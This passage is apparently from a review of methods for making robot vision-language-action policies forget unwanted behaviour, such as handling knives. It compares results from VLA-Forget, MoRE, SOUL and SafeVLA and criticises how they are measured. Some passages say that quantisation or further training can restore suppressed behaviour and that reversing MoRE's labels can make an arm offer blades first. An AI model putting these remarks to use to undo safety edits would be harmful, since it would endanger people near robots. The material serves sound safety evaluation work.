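| SalUn | 0.76 | 0.26 | 71 | 12 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.89 | 0.45 | 40 | 5 |
| NPO | 0.83 | 0.23 | 74 | 8 |
| VLA-Forget | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78 | 5 |

Gradient ascent and VLA-Forget look equally effective on the forget set, but the policy left by gradient ascent succeeds about half as often as the one left by VLA-Forget. This difference is visible on the retain set. Even VLA-Forget lowered the policy's accuracy by 21 points on behaviour it was supposed to keep, which is a lot for a selective edit.

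Ranjan and Polyzou say these figures are averages over five random seeds, with results typically varying by one to three points between seeds. But they list only one seed in their settings, with a note that the final paper should report five, so small differences deserve little weight.

### Editing one component at a time

To test whether all three stages are necessary, Ranjan and Polyzou also ran VLA-Forget on parts of OpenVLA.

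| Components edited | Forget accuracy drop | Task success (%) | Safety violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.80 | 65 | 12 |
| Projector | 0.75 | 75 | 15 |
| Language layers | 0.85 | 74 | 8 |
| Vision encoder and projector | 0.84 | 72 | 10 |
| Vision encoder and language layers | 0.89 | 70 | 6 |
| Projector and language layers | 0.86 | 77 | 6 |
| All three | 0.88 | 78 | 5 |
| All three, without the retain-preservation term | 0.93 | 64 | 4 |

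The paper concludes that the unwanted behaviour is spread across the whole policy. The table supports this for the projector and the language layers, since including both gives better results than including either alone. The evidence for the vision encoder is weaker, because adding it to the other two raised success and lowered violations by one point each, which is within the usual variation between seeds. The paper's reason for including it is that doing so makes the policy depend less on visual triggers.

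The last row shows how a developer can improve the forgetting scores by making the robot worse at its tasks. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold, from 0.000005 to 0.0005, had the same effect, reducing violations from 11% to 3% and task success from 80% to 62%. An arm that has lost much of its skill commits fewer violations simply because it completes fewer actions of any kind.

### Where task success and safety violations came from

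Researchers can't measure an edited policy's success rate from a recording, because the next image shows the result of the demonstrator's action regardless of what the policy does. To run a policy in a scene from Open X-Embodiment, they would need the original robot or a simulated copy of it.

In an appendix, Ranjan and Polyzou define task success as the share of successful rollouts on "LIBERO, Open X-Embodiment evaluation slices, or contradiction probes". The probes are instructions that conflict with the scene. They don't name a robot or simulator for the Open X-Embodiment results, and they don't give the number of rollouts. They define the safety violation rate as the share of test episodes in which the policy carries out the forbidden action, moves towards the wrong object, or continues a plausible movement when the instruction should have stopped it. How they detected these events is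 unclear.

The results also don't include either score for the unedited policy. A violation rate of 5% would be a large improvement if the original rate was 90%, but a modest one if it was 20%. The 17% rate after SSD suggests that the original rate was at least that high, unless SSD raised it.

In all three main comparisons (OpenVLA on two data sets and π0-FAST on one), the five methods rank in exactly the same order by retain accuracy as by task success. This is suspicious because prediction error rarely tracks behaviour so closely, and both scores may have come from recordings. The match could also be innocent, since all the edits started from one checkpoint and may differ mainly in how much damage they did. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, also found that prediction error and success gave the same ranking of five checkpoints that differed only in length of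 training.

Ranjan and Polyzou acknowledge that their benchmark-style settings may miss failures in longer tasks, control errors that build up, and unusual cases on real robots. They do not guarantee erasure and leave open whether VLA-Forget removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression, so their results show suppression at most.

### Forgetting that compression undoes

A household robot has limited computing power, so the company may compress the edited policy before shipping it. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.30 and 0.40, and the edit moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.30, so quantisation undoes the edit to that weight. Small changes spread over many weights are presumably the easiest to lose this way.

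The safety violation rates for OpenVLA changed as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Before compression | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| SalUn | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| NPO | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| VLA-Forget | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The gradient ascent and VLA-Forget policies initially committed the same number of violations, but after 4-bit compression the gradient ascent policy committed twice as many as the VLA-Forget policy. Ranjan and Polyzou attribute the difference to gradient ascent changing the whole model, while VLA-Forget changes only selected layers.

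SalUn does not fit this account. Its forget score, which is higher when the policy predicts the unwanted actions less well, fell from 89 to 78 with 4-bit compression, so the policy had recovered some of its ability to predict them. Yet its violation rate also fell, from 12% to 10%. Compression may have damaged the policy's general control of the arm. Task success after compression would help show whether it did, but the researchers do not report it.

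The company must at least test the compressed checkpoint it ships. If it also releases the full-precision weights, an owner can compress them and may recover some of the suppressed behaviour without recording any demonstrations. Further training takes more effort but may recover more.

### Wrong predictions that still pick up the knife

OpenVLA divides the range of each motion into 256 bins. If an edit shifted every prediction by one bin, accuracy on the forget set would fall to zero, yet the arm would move almost as before. The forget loss has the same weakness because it depends only on the probability of the recorded bin, not on how close the policy's most likely bin is to it.

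A policy can also make larger errors and still pick up a knife, because there are many ways to do it. If the demonstrator always approached the handle from the left, an edited policy that approaches from the right will score badly on every recording but still lift the knife. Cowling notes that some policies lose points for sensible movements that the demonstrator didn't make.

Averaging the error over a whole recording adds to the problem. In Huang and colleagues' example of a gripper moving a bottle, the grasp has to be precise, but the path to the destination can vary without affecting the outcome. Since the path takes up most of the recording and people vary it freely, it contributes most of the average error. An edit could therefore raise the forget loss a great deal by changing how the arm carries the knife, without changing the grasp.

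### Right predictions that still fail

A small increase in prediction error on the retain set can also mean a large drop in task success. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its steps and one such mistake ruins the attempt. Over 220 steps, the time limit for LIBERO's Spatial tasks, it succeeds with probability 0.999²²⁰, or about 80%. If an edit raises the rate of mistakes to 1%, accuracy on recordings falls only from 99.9% to 99.0%, but the success rate falls to about 11%. Real policies recover from some mistakes, so the true effect may be smaller. But a mistake can also take the arm into positions that no demonstrator reached, where further mistakes are more likely.

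The same accumulation of error can exaggerate an edit's effect on the unwanted behaviour, if a moderate rise in error stops the arm from reaching a knife that it could still grasp if it got there.

### Situations that no recording contains

Cowling compared prediction error with behaviour directly. He trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a single task, in which a low-cost arm picks up a green ball and drops it in a basket. He measured the prediction error of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and ran 930 rollouts on the physical arm. The policy type with the lowest prediction error, Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

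In 96% of the policy's rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. This failure could not show up in tests on the recordings, because the demonstrator always moved. Many recordings also began with a pause, during which a policy that held still was scored as correct. Removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70 but did not improve the prediction scores.

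SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, failed to start in 47% of its rollouts. With 200 demonstrations, it had almost the same prediction error as π0.5 (4.98 against 5.11), but it succeeded in 38% of rollouts, compared with 73% for π0.5. In the rollouts where the arm moved, their success rates were nearly equal, at 71% for SmolVLA and 73% for π0.5. Within those rollouts, lower prediction error was also strongly associated with success for SmolVLA (rank correlation −0.81). Cowling's study covers one task on one arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, so the exact rates will not carry over to other robots.

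A robot arm that stays parked after an edit to suppress knife use might, like SmolVLA, fail to start the task but still be able to do the rest. Testing on the forget set would not show whether this is so, because the set covers only positions the demonstrators passed through, and the edit raised the forget loss only in those positions. If someone bumps the arm, or it has just put down a cup near the knife block, it may be in a position the forget set doesn't cover.

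### How far prediction error can be trusted

Cowling's result has several precedents. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best policy on one task succeeded in 80.7% of attempts, while the policy with the lowest validation loss (prediction loss on recordings kept out of training) succeeded in 2.7%. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) compared six policies on a real robot and found an average correlation of only 0.308 between validation error and success. Results from a simulator that the researchers had matched to the real scene had a correlation of 0.924 with success on the real robot. *AutoEval* (2025) tested six general-purpose policies, including OpenVLA, on real arms and found that policies with lower validation error tended to perform worse. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023) is an exception.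 Across four checkpoints from one training run, reward on the real robot rose as validation error fell.

A developer testing an edit compares the same policy before and after it, which is more like comparing checkpoints from one training run than comparing different policies. Even within one run, prediction error can be a poor guide to performance. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, validation loss was lowest early in training but performance peaked much later, and in many cases success rose while the loss was rising. An edit also changes a policy in ways that ordinary training does not, and none of these four studies tested edited policies.

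For policies that generate smooth movements instead of tokens, the loss can be a poor guide even to the policy's own output. Diffusion Policy and π0.5 turn random noise into a movement, and their training loss measures how well they repair a recorded movement corrupted with noise. In Cowling's experiments, the loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA on unseen demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the movements they produced stayed level or fell by as much as 29%. The error of the finished movement is a safer measure, because a developer who drives up the forget loss of such a policy could see a fivefold increase while the arm reaches for the knife as accurately as ever.

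Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran closed-loop tests of gradient ascent as a way to suppress a fault in which the arm carries on as if it had achieved something it had not. For example, it closes its gripper on air and then moves the empty gripper to the basket. They applied gradient ascent to recordings of failed attempts that showed the fault, which should have made the fault rarer. In OpenVLA, it instead rose from 70 to 84% of rollouts, and task success fell from 26% to zero. In π0.5, it rose from 40 to 60%, and success fell from 41.9 to 4.8%.

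Gradient ascent had pushed the policies away from the recorded actions without training them toward better ones, and an arm with damaged control probably closes its gripper on air more often. It would also pick up knives less often, because that takes skill, so the company could mistake damaged control for a successful edit.

More selective scoring reduces some of these problems. Huang and colleagues had an AI model watch each recording and mark the moments that decide the outcome, such as a grasp or an insertion. They measured error only at those moments and allowed for small differences in timing. Across 27 checkpoints, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success in simulation from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. In one group of five checkpoints that differed in the amount of training data, those with higher ordinary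 error tended to succeed more often (+0.90), but the selective measure gave the expected negative correlation (−0.70). The selective measure was less reliable on unfamiliar skills (−0.69), and on physical robots when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations.

For the knife arm, the company could separately score the moments when the fingers close around the handle, without running a robot. If the policy still predicts those moments well after the edit, the grasp has probably survived. If it predicts them badly, it may have lost the grasp or switched to one the demonstrators never used. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can misjudge policies that succeed using an approach missing from the demonstrations.

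## Trials in simulators and on physical robots

Several research groups have run their policies in simulators and on physical robots and counted how the attempts ended, because recordings can't show whether an edited policy would have moved the arm to the knife. These trials can show whether a robot now does the task in an acceptable way or fails at it, a difference that a high forget loss doesn't reveal.

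In *Behavior Uncloning*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited policies that had learned several ways of doing the same task, called behaviour modes. In one task, a robot arm hands a knife to a person. The policy learned both handle-first and blade-first handovers because the demonstrations included both. The aim was to suppress the blade-first mode while keeping the policy able to hand over the knife.

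### How MoRE redirects a policy

The method, MoRE (Mode Redirection), starts from recorded attempts labelled by mode, which can be the original demonstrations or new rollouts of the policy. The researchers train a small classifier to recognise the mode at each moment from numbers inside the policy. In π0.5, the classifier's input is the language model's last-layer output, averaged into a list of 2,048 numbers. In Diffusion Policy, its input is the observation and the movement the policy is about to make.

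The researchers then freeze the classifier and train the policy for fewer than 500 steps to minimise

L = L_retain + γ·L_redirect

where γ sets the weight of the redirection. The retain loss is the policy's ordinary imitation loss on recordings of the wanted modes. The redirect loss applies to moments from unwanted recordings:

L_redirect = −log Σ q(m), summed over all modes m in S

Here S is the set of acceptable modes and q(m) is the probability the classifier gives mode m. If the classifier gives handle-first a probability of 0.2 at some moment in a blade-first recording, the loss is 1.61. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11. Since the classifier no longer changes, training can lower the loss only by changing the policy. Unlike gradient ascent, MoRE pushes the policy towards a particular alternative.

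MoRE redirects only some moments of an unwanted recording. Once an arm has gripped the knife by the handle, it can only hold out the blade, and pushing it towards a handle-first movement at that point would mostly spoil its control. The researchers therefore apply a mask, so that a moment from a blade-first recording counts towards the redirect loss only if the classifier gives blade-first a probability below 0.5. This mostly happens early on, while the arm could still make either movement. After the edit, they discard the classifier, and the robot runs the policy at its original speed.

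Wang and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. On a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal by a left or a right route, the robot took the wanted route in 84.3% of rollouts with the full method. With the retain loss alone, it reached the goal every time but took the wanted route in only 49.0% of rollouts, about as often as before. With the redirect loss alone, it took the wanted route in 27.0% and failed to reach the goal in 47%. Removing the mask had a smaller effect, lowering success on a task called Push-Wall from 80.7% to 72.7%.

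The mask also limits what the edit can suppress, because the redirection doesn't cover the late part of a blade-first handover. If someone places the knife in the gripper by its handle and lets the edited policy take over, the arm may well finish the handover blade-first. Wang and colleagues started their rollouts from the ordinary beginning of each task, so they didn't test this.

### What became of the unwanted mode

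Wang and colleagues report how often the robot completed the task in any mode and how often it did so in a wanted mode. The difference is the share of rollouts in which it completed the task in an unwanted mode. The table shows the wanted and unwanted shares before and after the edit, as percentages of all rollouts. Some of the starting figures for π0.5 can be calculated from others because every completed attempt belongs to exactly one mode.

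| Policy and task | Wanted mode | Unwanted mode | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, Push-T | 50.0 → 98.3 | 50.0 → 0.4 | 0 → 1.3 |
| Diffusion Policy, Push-Wall | 37.0 → 80.7 | 37.0 → 0 | 26.0 → 19.3 |
| Diffusion Policy, Push-Pillars | 21.5 → 72.3 | 64.5 → 8.4 | 14.0 → 19.3 |
| Diffusion Policy, four-legged robot | 50.0 → 84.3 | 50.0 → 0.4 | 0 → 15.3 |
| π0.5, Push-Wall | 41.0 → 72.0 | 41.0 → 7.0 | 18.0 → 21.0 |
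| π0.5, Push-Pillars | 20.5 → 59.0 | 61.5 → 28.0 | 18.0 → 13.0 |

Push-Pillars has four routes and the other tasks have two. The researchers made a separate edit for each route they wanted to keep, and the figures average over those edits. They ran 150 rollouts for each edit of Diffusion Policy (50 starting states for each of three training runs) and 50 rollouts for each edit of π0.5.

With Diffusion Policy, the unwanted mode almost disappeared from three of the four tasks. The 0.4% left on Push-T comes from a single rollout in 300. But the robot did not always switch to the wanted mode. The four-legged robot stopped taking an unwanted route that it had taken half the time, and about 15 of those 50 percentage points became failures.

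Much more of the unwanted behavior remained after the edits of π0.5. On Push-Pillars, an average of 28% of rollouts still ended on a route that the edit was meant to suppress, and results varied widely between routes. When the wanted route was the one labelled RG, the edited policy took it in 42% of rollouts and one of the three unwanted routes in 46%. The edit removed only about half of the unwanted completions in every version of the task. When two routes were acceptable, they fell from 41.0% to 17.7%, and when three were, from 20.5% to 10.5%.

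One possible reason is that the classifier reads the two policies at different points. In Diffusion Policy it receives the planned movement, so training can meet the classifier's criterion only by changing that movement or the policy's estimate of it. In π0.5 it receives the language model's output, before the component that generates the movement, so training could change that output enough to meet the criterion without changing the route. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation. However, in simulation they assign routes by geometry rather than with the classifier, so a policy that met the criterion without changing its route would not raise the measured success rate.

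A low rate of unwanted behaviour after an edit is also not enough to show that the edit was good. On Push-Pillars with Diffusion Policy, the researchers compared MoRE with contrastive preference learning, which updates a policy from preferred and rejected attempts. Contrastive preference learning left slightly less of the unwanted modes than MoRE did, 7.5% against 8.4%. But its policy failed in 43% of rollouts, against 19.3% with MoRE, so a company that compared only the unwanted behaviour would have chosen the more damaged policy.

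The subtraction probably understates how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, because it counts only completed attempts. If an arm holds out a knife blade-first and then drops it, it has failed the task, so the attempt appears in the last column of the table. For a policy that fails one attempt in five, the subtraction could miss many instances of the behaviour. The people running a safety test would also need to record what the arm did in failed attempts.

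MoRE doesn't require the original training data, which matters to a company editing a policy it bought. On Push-T, the researchers ran the unedited policy, labelled 100 of its rollouts, and used those for the edit. Success in the wanted mode rose from 48% to 88%, a smaller gain than with demonstrations, and no rollout ended in the unwanted mode.

### Twenty handovers with a real knife

The physical trials used a Franka Research 3 arm and 40 demonstrations of each mode. Three tasks used Diffusion Policy: placing a knife in a hand or in a box, placing a bottle in one of three positions, and moving a block around an obstacle. The trials ran 20 rollouts per edit, or 10 for the bottle task. The edited policies succeeded in 75 to 100% of rollouts, and none completed a task in an unwanted mode.

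The knife handover used π0.5. After an edit meant to make the arm offer the handle first, it did so in 12 of 20 attempts, offered the blade first in three, and failed in five. That record would be alarming in a household robot. After the opposite edit, the arm offered the blade first in 16 of 20 attempts. The labels determine which behavior the edit favors, so a hostile owner with the original policy could use the same procedure to make a robot more dangerous.

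Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. If the attempts are independent, three blade-first handovers in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 38% at the 95% confidence level. Even zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and zero in 10 with up to 26%. The simulated Push-Wall edits produced no unwanted completions in 300 rollouts, which puts the upper limit at about 1% for the conditions in that simulator.

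MoRE also needs an acceptable way of doing the task. An arm that has learned to present a knife's handle can still find, grip and carry knives, and the retain loss preserves those skills. Wang and colleagues describe MoRE as a way to control modes, not as a certified safety layer. Even a flawless result on the handover task would not justify a company printing "cannot pick up knives" on the box, because it would only be evidence of how the arm handles them.

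### Suppressing an error with SOUL

Lee and colleagues used closed-loop trials to develop an alternative to gradient ascent. Their method, SOUL, aims to suppress state hallucination, a fault in which an arm acts as though it has grasped an object when it has not. SOUL works on features inside the policy, identified by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns. The autoencoder supplied 4,096 possible features, of which 100 could be active for each image patch.

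The researchers ran the unedited policy and sorted its rollouts into clean successes, failures with the fault, and failures without it. For each feature in each region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, they took the highest activation in every rollout and averaged it by outcome. They then computed

s = m_fault − ½(m_clean + m_other)

where each m is one of those averages. The score is high for a feature that is unusually active in failures with the fault. The final ranking also favours features that distinguish these failures from other failures, and penalises features associated with success. SOUL trains the policy to reduce the activation of the five highest-ranked combinations of feature and region on faulty rollouts, and to raise the activation of five combinations associated with clean success.

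The tests covered three pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO-Plus with altered lighting and backgrounds, and six from RoboCasa. The table shows the percentage of rollouts with each outcome before and after the edit.

| Outcome | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0 → 44.0 | 40.0 → 22.9 |
| Gripper closes on air | 70.0 → 44.0 | 39.0 → 22.9 |
| Arm carries nothing to the destination | 38.0 → 20.0 | 7.6 → 3.8 |
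| Gripper opens there with nothing in it | 16.0 → 6.0 | 1.9 → 0 |
| Task success | 26.0 → 58.0 | 41.9 → 54.3 |
| Success without state hallucination | 16.0 → 52.0 | 39.0 → 52.4 |

Gradient ascent raised OpenVLA's hallucination rate to 84% and cut its success rate to zero, so choosing what to suppress clearly helped. Choosing it by image region also helped. Averaged over the two policies, 33.5% of rollouts still showed the fault, compared with 45.8% when the researchers ignored the regions.

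It is less clear that SOUL suppressed the tendency to carry on after a failed grasp. Before the edit, OpenVLA closed its gripper on air in 70% of rollouts and moved an empty gripper to the destination in 38%, a little over half as many. After the edit, the figures were 44% and 20%, so the second was a little under half the first. For π0.5, the second figure was about 19% of the first before the edit and 17% after. The policies moved an empty gripper to the destination less often mainly because they missed the object less often. SOUL may therefore have improved their grasping more than it changed what they do after a miss.

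SOUL is a poor model for suppressing a skill because its target is an error. A more capable arm makes the error less often, so forgetting the error is compatible with retaining other skills. But forgetting how to pick up knives conflicts with retaining the ability to handle spoons, because the two skills overlap. This difference hardly matters to a user who wants a reliable robot.

Lee and colleagues also compared rollouts before and after the edit. On average, 89% of the tasks and steps that had gone well still went well, and 40% of the failed tasks now succeeded. Some of these changes may be due to chance, at least for π0.5, which starts each movement from random noise. Running the unedited policy twice would show how many outcomes change without any edit.

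On a physical Franka arm, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with the fault fell by 22. The trial had 50 rollouts across the two policies. If each policy had 25, a 20-point gain is five rollouts.

### Two meanings of transfer

Researchers say that an edit "transfers" in two different situations. Suppose the knife company has suppressed knife handling on a kitchen counter. In reapplication, it collects new recordings with scissors, runs the same editing procedure again, and finds that it works for scissors too. In carry-over, it tests whether the arm it has already edited also leaves knives in a drawer alone. Reapplication is a good reason to adopt a method, but only carry-over supports the claim on the box.

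Wang and colleagues report that MoRE transfers to π0.5, to tasks with more modes, to a walking robot and to physical arms. By this they mean that the method can be reapplied. In each case they trained a policy on the new task, trained a classifier and made a new edit. The policy that places a knife and the policy that hands one over are separate checkpoints of different types. Nobody ran either policy on the other's task, so it is unknown whether an edit against presenting the blade in a handover has any effect when the arm puts the knife down. Wang and colleagues did run the edited checkpoints from new starting positions, which is a narrow form of carry-over.

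The evidence for SOUL also comes mainly from tasks the edit was made for. Lee and colleagues edited OpenVLA for its LIBERO-Plus tasks and π0.5 for its RoboCasa tasks, and describe no test on a task left out of the edit. Their trials are broader than a standard benchmark because they vary the lighting and backgrounds, but the task and the fault stay the same.

In its real-arm trials, MoRE trained policies on real demonstrations and then edited them. SOUL adapted each policy to its task on the real arm before editing it. Neither paper edited a policy in simulation and then counted how often the unwanted behaviour returned on hardware. Their results show that these edits can work on a physical arm, but not that suppression achieved on a simulated benchmark survives the move to one.

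### Restraint in unfamiliar houses

The best evidence that suppression carries over to the real world comes from a training method that teaches a robot to avoid careless behaviour. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from SPOC, a policy that controls a mobile robot with an arm and had learned from expert attempts in simulated houses. *SafeVLA* trained it further to find objects, pick them up, or fetch them from another room. During this training, the simulator added a penalty of 1 whenever the robot broke one of five rules. The robot was not allowed to get stuck or collide in tight corners, hit an obstacle that had just gone out of view, damage fragile objects near its target, knock down something precarious such as a knife on the edge of a table, or touch dangerous equipment.

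Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise the expected reward J_r for completing tasks. SafeVLA maximises J_r subject to J_c ≤ b, where J_c is the expected total cost of an attempt and b is a limit. In practice, the policy's weights change so as to minimise

−J_r + λ·J_c

while the penalty λ changes by

λ ← λ + α(J_c − b)

with α setting the speed. As long as the robot exceeds the limit, each violation becomes more expensive. Once it stays below the limit, the penalty falls and training can concentrate on the task. Zhang and colleagues set b at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached, where FLaRe is the same starting policy trained for task success alone.

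All the tests took place in houses that the robot had not seen in training. When finding objects, FLaRe incurred a cost of 12.36 per attempt and succeeded in 82.2% of attempts. SafeVLA incurred 1.85 and succeeded in 86.5%. Summed over the three kinds of task, the cost fell by 83.58%. The researchers then took the trained policy for finding objects and changed the conditions further:

| Condition | Success (%) | Cost per attempt |
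|---|---|---|
| New houses only | 86.5 | 1.85 |
| Changed colours of walls, floors and doors | 80.4 | 3.10 |
| Changed lighting | 83.3 | 2.49 |
| Changed materials of objects | 83.9 | 2.98 |
| Colours, lighting and materials together | 81.7 | 3.21 |
| Synonyms in the instruction | 74.9 | 2.51 |
| Changed sentence structure | 82.9 | 3.96 |
| Garbled instruction | 29.6 | 2.55 |
| Flipped camera image | 62.8 | 3.54 |

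SafeVLA's cost roughly doubled in the worst cases but stayed well below FLaRe's cost in ordinary conditions. Synonyms alone raised FLaRe's cost from 12.36 to 41.48. SafeVLA was less steady on its other tasks, where changed colours raised its cost from 0.37 to 1.82 for picking up objects and from about 9 to more than 15 for fetching them.

A further test used 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals. SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, and their success rates were similar (39% and 37%). In the group of scenes that included hospitals and kitchens, both succeeded in 32% of attempts, but SafeVLA's cost was 0.4 and FLaRe's was 3.5. An edit that only damaged the policy would not give a much lower cost at a similar success rate.

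Zhang and colleagues also tested the policy on five rules that they had not used in training, such as not hitting walls and not knocking things over. Its total cost was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. This is weaker evidence of generalisation to unseen rules than they suggest, because they also found that the original rules covered 95 to 100% of the violations of each new rule. Training had therefore already penalised nearly all of this behaviour.

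They also built scenes in which no policy could complete the task. FLaRe's average cost in these scenes was 71.68 and SafeVLA's was 2.20. They observed that SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously before largely stopping. Stopping is often the right response to an impossible task, but a robot that isn't moving can't run into things, so the low cost is only partly evidence of careful movement.

Varied training seems to explain much of the carry-over. Training with the same method in simplified one-room scenes without the special hazards raised the safety-violation score for finding objects from 1.85 to 5.01 and lowered the success rate from 86.5% to 64.5%. This suggests that the knife company would do better to edit its arm using many blades in many rooms than to refine the edit for one knife on one counter.

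SafeVLA still has limits as a model for suppression. A cost of 1.85 means nearly two violations per attempt, which would be far too many if each were a knife pickup. The method limits only the average, so an occasional bad attempt is still possible. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises penalties of this kind for leaving residual violations or making a robot too cautious. Its own method trains the policy to pursue its task in safe regions and to recover when it nears an unsafe one. Across five benchmarks, it reports a safety cost 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's.

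Zhang and colleagues also ran their trained policy on a physical robot with two arms, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. Of the trials described here, this comes closest to testing whether suppression carries over from a simulator to the real world. But they give only videos of it, without success rates or costs, and they replaced the raw camera images with estimates of where objects were. They name their reliance on simulation as a main limitation.

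### A filter outside the policy

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, left the policy's weights alone and added a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the object most likely to be in the way. Further software locates that object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and a second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. At each step, AEGIS replaces the policy's action u₀ with the action u that solves

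minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −10h

where h measures the gap between the ellipsoids and ḣ is the rate at which it changes. The closer the gripper gets, the more slowly it may approach. When the policy's own action already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

SafeLIBERO, the benchmark used to test the AEGIS filter, adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, with 50 attempts at each, for a total of 1,600. π0.5 avoided a collision in 18.69% of attempts without the filter and in 77.85% with it. Its task success also rose, from 50.88% to 68.13%, because it knocked obstacles onto the objects it needed less often. The filter required no training on these tasks, so whether its effect carries over to other settings depends on whether it can find the obstacle, not on what the policy has learned.

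That dependence is also the filter's main weakness. The mathematical guarantee against collisions holds only if the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to cases where these conditions were not met, and to parts of the arm that the filter does not track. The vision-language model also received a list of suggested obstacle names, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might not have. A similar filter for knives could stop the gripper from reaching a bread knife that no edit had covered, but it would miss a knife hidden under a tea towel.

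## Comparisons with a policy retrained without the unwanted data

Trials measure how often an edited arm still picks up knives, but the company also needs a target for that rate. A retrained reference gives a better target than zero, because an arm that never moves also scores zero. To make the reference, the company repeats the original training without the unwanted recordings. This reference shows how the arm would have behaved if those recordings had never existed.

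### What the edited policy has to match

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that researchers should speak of unlearning only when they hold a model to this standard. They write about language models, but their definition applies equally to robots. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the data left after deleting F from D. Training involves chance, so training on R can produce many slightly different models. An exact unlearning method would produce edited models with the same distribution as models trained on R. This is rarely attainable for large models, so the practical version requires only

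Dist(edited models, models trained on R) ≤ τ

where Dist measures the difference, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is a tolerance.

Matching a retrained policy is a stricter requirement than a low success rate on the forget set. Suppose an arm retrained without knife demonstrations still lifts a knife in 10% of attempts, because the handle resembles a spoon's. An edited arm that never lifts a knife doesn't match this reference, and neither does one that has become clumsier with cups. The edited arm must also lose anything else it learned only from the deleted recordings. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning copied without permission, which might refuse the copied problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. The arm could likewise have learned to handle screwdrivers from the knife recordings, in which case an edited arm that matched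 the reference would be worse with them too.

### Why one retrained policy is not enough

If the company retrained only once and the retrained policy behaved differently from its edited arm, it would not know whether the edit or chance caused the difference. Robot policies vary a lot between training runs. In *TAVIS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that direct their own gaze, three training runs of one π0 policy had average success rates between 23.8 and 38.8% with a fixed camera. Cowling trained four copies of SmolVLA on the same 200 demonstrations. The copies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their prediction errors differed by only about 1%. Test scores also vary, and *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that even a single checkpoint does not score the same twice.

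This variation affects comparisons in PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three policies on 286 demonstrations, 80 of which aimed at a mirror image of the goal, and five more on only the 206 good ones. The five retrained policies averaged 72.6% success and the other three 57.9%. But the worst retrained policy scored 64.4% and the best of the other three 63.2%, so a researcher with one of each could have found a gap anywhere from 1 to 24 points.

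The policy that the company starts from varies in the same way. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each of their scenarios and edited each one ten times. If a researcher trains I models and edits each J times, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_edit / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance that comes from training and σ²_edit the variance that comes from the edit. With one trained model, even an unlimited number of edits leaves σ²_train in place. The problem is worst for methods that involve no chance, such as selective synaptic dampening, because repeating the edit on the same model gives exactly the same result. In one group of tests, its accuracy on the forget set varied between starting models with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points.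 Retrained models typically varied less than this, so several retrained references do not remove the need for several edited policies.

### Thirty demonstrations of a misplaced cup

Li and colleagues apply this standard to a physical arm in their main experiment. They recorded 130 demonstrations of moving a cup to a target. The operator seated the cup properly in 100 of them and released it at a displaced point in the other 30, which toppled the target object. Each edit was meant to undo the effect of those 30 demonstrations.

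The experiments used three kinds of policy. ACT, which predicts chunks of 50 joint positions, and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. The third, π0.5, kept its pretrained network frozen, and only a small adapter was trained on the demonstrations. The retrained reference for ACT and Diffusion Policy was therefore a new policy trained on the 100 good demonstrations, but for π0.5 it was only a new adapter on the old network.

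They compared three edits:

- redirection, which belongs to the same family as MoRE and trains the policy towards recorded good actions at the points where a bad demonstration starts to go wrong;
- gradient ascent on the 30 bad demonstrations;
- fine-tuning, meaning further training on the 100 good demonstrations for the same number of steps, to show how much of any improvement comes simply from more good training.

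### How far the actions moved

The researchers compared behaviour by giving the edited and retrained policies the same recorded observations and averaging the differences between their planned joint positions. They compared independently retrained policies with each other in the same way. This second average is the floor, and an edited policy that reaches it is as close to a retrained policy as retrained policies are to each other.

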